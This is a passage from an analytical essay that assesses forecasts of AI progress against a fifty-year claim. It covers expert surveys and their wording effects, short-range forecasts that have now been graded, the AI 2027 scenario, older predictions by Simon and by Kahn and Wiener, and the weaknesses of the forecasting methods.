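Survey forecasts looked steady before 2022, but some researchers had changed their minds substantially. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which first-time respondents also gave a date of 2060. When the same team went back to people who had answered in 2016, that group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, from well before Newman's deadline to just after it.

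AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that calls advanced AI "sooner than we thought". One forecast moved later, though. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2050. In December 2024 the median forecast was about 2054, but AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

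The survey result nearest to Newman's claim comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. But the survey's definition of that milestone was weaker than the one in later surveys and did not cover new materials.

None of these questions is about a 10. The closest is from the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and is about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of it and an 80% chance within thirty. For those thirty years to end by 2075, high-level machine intelligence would have to exist by 2045, and respondents to the 2023 survey gave that slightly less than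 even odds. Multiplying that probability by 80% gives a nearly 40% chance of a dramatic increase by 2075. The chance would be somewhat higher if we included cases where the machines arrive after 2045 but progress speeds up in less than thirty years. This estimate combines two groups surveyed seven years apart, so it is only a rough guide to what researchers' answers imply.

### How one survey produced both 2047 and 2116

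The 2047 date falls well within Newman's fifty years, and the 2116 date falls far outside them. Yet the two questions differ mainly in that one covers every task and the other every occupation, and respondents were told to ignore adoption in both. Because an occupation consists of tasks, the second milestone should arrive with the first. The blog post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* concludes that the contrast "makes no sense".

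Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking about that job may have led them to give a later date. They may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

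Wording also affects the answers to both questions in a second way. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance of reaching it by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away among those who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. Nobody knows which way of asking produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues average the two.

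Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts and published the raw answers. The two effects together are startling.

| Question in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| When will machines have a 90% chance of doing every task? | In 50 years |
| What is the chance that machines can do every task within 40 years? | 50% |
| When will machines have a 50% chance of doing every occupation? | In 70 years |
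| What is the chance that machines can do every occupation within 50 years? | 10% |

Researchers from the same pool gave nearly the same event either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening by 2073, two years before Newman's deadline. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference comes from the wording rather than from who answered. People can therefore cite one row as expert support for the fifty-year claim and the other as expert opinion against it.

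*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers about tasks and occupations and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski found that news coverage had mostly used the earlier date, for tasks, so a combined figure is fairer. Individual answers varied widely, so the combined figure doesn't mean that the typical researcher gives even odds for 2073. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. When asked about all occupations by 2080 or 2100, most people gave answers near zero or near 100%.

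The answers about single tasks are also inconsistent. Researchers expected machines to do *every* task by 2047 but not to solve a famous mathematical problem until about 2050. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, ten years before it could solve such a problem. A machine has since solved one, but no robot can yet wire a house. When asked in 2023 which occupations would be among the last to be automated, respondents named more jobs in computing and mathematics than in any other category.

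### Forecasts that have come due

Shorter-range forecasts have definite results. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and serves on the LEAP panel, reviewed the previous eighteen months, including his own forecasts.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math questions | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
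| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
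| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

Todd's forecasts were mostly higher than those of the other panelists, so most people missed on the two benchmarks by even more than Todd did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that the public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred.

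He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has risen slowly for a year can suddenly rise quickly.

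The first mistake seems to have persisted in other forecasts. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the tasks in the third row would be by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours only extended METR's longer-run trend, and the Mythos preview nearly reached that length within three weeks. The superforecasters may have learned from their misses. They now expect eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expect them by 2030 and the public by 2037.

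The largest miss was in mathematics, where Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd thinks company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early. He suggests that what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher, counting only one success in five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The anonymous site collects the most widely publicized predictions, so its sample is small and unrepresentative. It also counts anything late as a miss, but a forecast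 that comes true a year late can still support a claim about 2075, even if it is useless to an investor.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made dozens of dated predictions, which its authors have graded by comparing how fast each quantity changed with its pace in the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of predicted progress took about eighteen months. A July update raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd, citing their August post, gives a range of 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made.

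The story's forecasts were too high for a coding benchmark and too low for revenue. In the story, AI scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best real model scored 74.5%. The leading company in the story had revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Even a forecast this specific can be scored in different ways. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions rather than categories of prediction, the 65% figure rose to 75%. Their graph of task length also contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace their model should have produced. They also graded their own forecast, though they published every prediction so that others could check.

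By November the same group thought progress was five months ahead of the scenario, measured by how much AI speeds up research. In February, this had been one of the measures on which they found progress behind the scenario. Because the scenario looked too fast in its first year and too slow in its second, it will be some time before forecasts for the years after 2027 can be given a final grade.

### Older predictions

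In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He would have been wrong even with a fifty-year deadline, since machines were still far from able to do so in 2015.

Simon was better at predicting what would happen than when. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, after about forty. Simon's later forecast, that machines would do all human work, has already taken three times as long as he predicted. If it also ended up taking four times as long, it would come true by 2045. Scaling one forecast by another's error is not a reliable method, but the chess forecast shows that a forecaster can be badly wrong about a date and still be right about the technology.

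Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 study. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Most of the 95 dates hadn't arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that the two groups gave similar answers but not that they were equally accurate. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, therefore goes too far in citing 2012 research, apparently this study, for the claim that experts' long-term predictions are no more accurate than the public's.

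Little research exists on forecasts beyond ten years in other fields. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for such forecasts in 2019 and concluded that one could learn little from them, mainly because few people had stated theirs precisely enough to score. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, later scored some geopolitical forecasts that covered up to 25 years. Specialists beat nonspecialists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not on which borders would move. Forecasts over such spans can therefore be tested, but Tetlock deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas AI reaching a 10 would mean rapid change.

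The most relevant test may be a list that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002. The panel thought that fewer than half of the predictions were good and had come true in time, but that about 80% of those on computers and communications met both criteria. This favors the first of Newman's pillars over the other two, because Kahn and Wiener predicted what computers would do over a third of a century much better than they predicted things that people would have to build, test or persuade others to accept.

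### Amara's law

Newman uses Amara's law to explain how he can be both cautious about the next few years and bold about the next fifty. Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future in California, offered the law as an observation, and it isn't based on a data set.

Amara's law fits the internet and factory electrification well, but it fits supersonic airliners badly, because people overestimated those in both the short and long run. People quote the law about technologies that eventually succeeded, so its claim that we underestimate long-run effects will always look true. The law also sets no length for the short run, so when a forecast like Simon's twenty years proves too short, a believer can always reply that the long run hasn't started.

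Todd's scores contradict the first half of the law, because nearly everyone expected too little of AI over eighteen months. The law might instead concern AI's effects on the world, but most people rightly predicted that little would change, so they didn't overestimate those effects either. Newman's case for a timeline of decades would be stronger if it rested on his specific reasons, such as AI's inability to learn on the job, and his case for a 10 needs more support than a saying about the long run.

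### Weaknesses the methods share

RAND's 2026 review finds that forecast dates have moved earlier across surveys, markets and models. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It does somewhat, but the methods are less independent than they seem, because panelists read the same METR charts that modelers extrapolate, and survey respondents use the same chatbots.

Forecasts depend as much on definitions as on evidence. Cotra (2026) notes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that changing the definition can double or triple the median time for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She had defined full automation of AI research as the point at which firing all of a leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a number she calls arbitrary. An earlier milestone on her list is when machines could *just barely* make progress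 without people. Farming hasn't reached that milestone, because every tractor would stand idle without people.

Sarma and colleagues also find that too few forecasts have been settled to show which forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Benchmarks add to this problem because models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years, so a question about 2035 can't easily rely on a test that will be obsolete in 2028.

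Much of the best evidence comes from companies with money at stake. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, but their own review shows how hard that is. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, which the human researchers then checked and revised.

People inside the AI companies expect much more than the public does. In a survey by Anthropic, 91% of its staff and 39% of American adults thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) also found that 59% of staff, but only 26% of adults who use AI at work, say it cuts the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters.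 The staff may be optimistic because they own shares, or because they have seen more of what AI can do. Todd's review favors the second explanation for forecasts of a year or two, but it can't settle the question for forecasts about 2075, because Anthropic's engineers have no inside information that far ahead.

Forecasts can also change what happens, and some are widely discussed. The 2016 survey was the world's sixteenth most discussed paper of the following year, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A prediction of AGI by 2030 helps a company raise money for chips, which brings AGI closer, but the same prediction may persuade governments to slow AI development. If a warning leads to a pause and the predicted event doesn't happen, simple scoring counts the forecast as wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the date would change under a particular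 policy.

### A disagreement about history

Better scoring would settle less than one might hope if the forecasters are really disagreeing about something else. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that they are. Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. In their view the two camps differ less about the technology than about three other matters:

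- whether intelligence can exist outside biology
- what span of time a prediction should cover
- whether technology follows a predictable path over the long run.

They trace the transformationalist view through people who found an accelerating curve in history and extended it. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams reasoned from the doubling of coal output that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that a singularity was more certain than how it would be reached. Ray Kurzweil accepted that every technology levels off, but held that one that improves faster always replaces it, so the overall curve keeps rising.

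Fisher and Severini call people strong transformationalists if they think the outcome is inevitable and weak ones if they think it is only likely. Newman is a weak transformationalist, since his forecast depends on nobody stopping AI development. But like Kurzweil, he extrapolates from past progress, arguing that the chip industry always found a new method and that AI has similar momentum. A skeptic can accept everything he says about current models and still reply that past progress doesn't guarantee anyone will find the next method.

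The argument explains much of the dispute over 2075, since Newman and the reader who saw straight segments in his graph were looking at the same data about the past. It explains much less of the dispute over 2027 or 2030. The technical evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to change their dates within weeks, without changing anyone's philosophy of history. Technical evidence counts for less as the date gets further away, so forecasters have to rely more on their views about how technology usually develops.

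Fisher and Severini add that believing a transformation is imminent creates pressure to get there first. Vinge had given human competition as one of his reasons for expecting a singularity, so the belief can help cause what it predicts. The forecast could still be correct, but its success would be partly due to its own influence.

### From eighteen months to fifty years

The forecasts Todd scored cover eighteen months, or 3% of fifty years, and their results are correlated. Better models raise math scores, coding scores and revenue together, so a panelist who underestimated the models would miss on all of them. Treating the whole record as one or two pieces of evidence is safer than treating it as six.

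AI could make such fast progress for a few years whether it later reaches a 10 or stalls at an 8 or a 9. Suppose this progress is only twice as likely if a 10 is coming by 2075 as it is if AI will stall. Someone who started at 12%, the estimate from Davidson's prior, should then move to about 21%, and someone who started at 50% should move to 67%.

The record also covers only part of the claim, with strong evidence on software but none on robots or new materials. The cautious forecasters were right about GDP and employment, the items closest to what Silver's scale measures. The record can't show whether computing will keep growing after the 2030s or whether governments will intervene.

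A fifty-year deadline leaves room for errors in timing. If a 10 is forecast in twelve years, it could take four times as long, as computer chess did after Simon and Newell's forecast, and still arrive just before 2075. If it is forecast in thirty years, it could take only about 60% longer and still meet the deadline. People who expect AGI by 2030 therefore have plenty of room to be wrong about dates, provided they are right that nothing essential is missing. Newman has less room if robots take another thirty years.

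Better evidence would come from forecasts that take five to fifteen years to settle and cover the slower changes the claim depends on. For example, forecasters could predict now how many robots factories will have in 2032. The LEAP panel's estimate of an 11% chance of a level 10 by 2040 is also on record, though if AI has not reached that level by then, the fifty-year window will still have about 35 years left.
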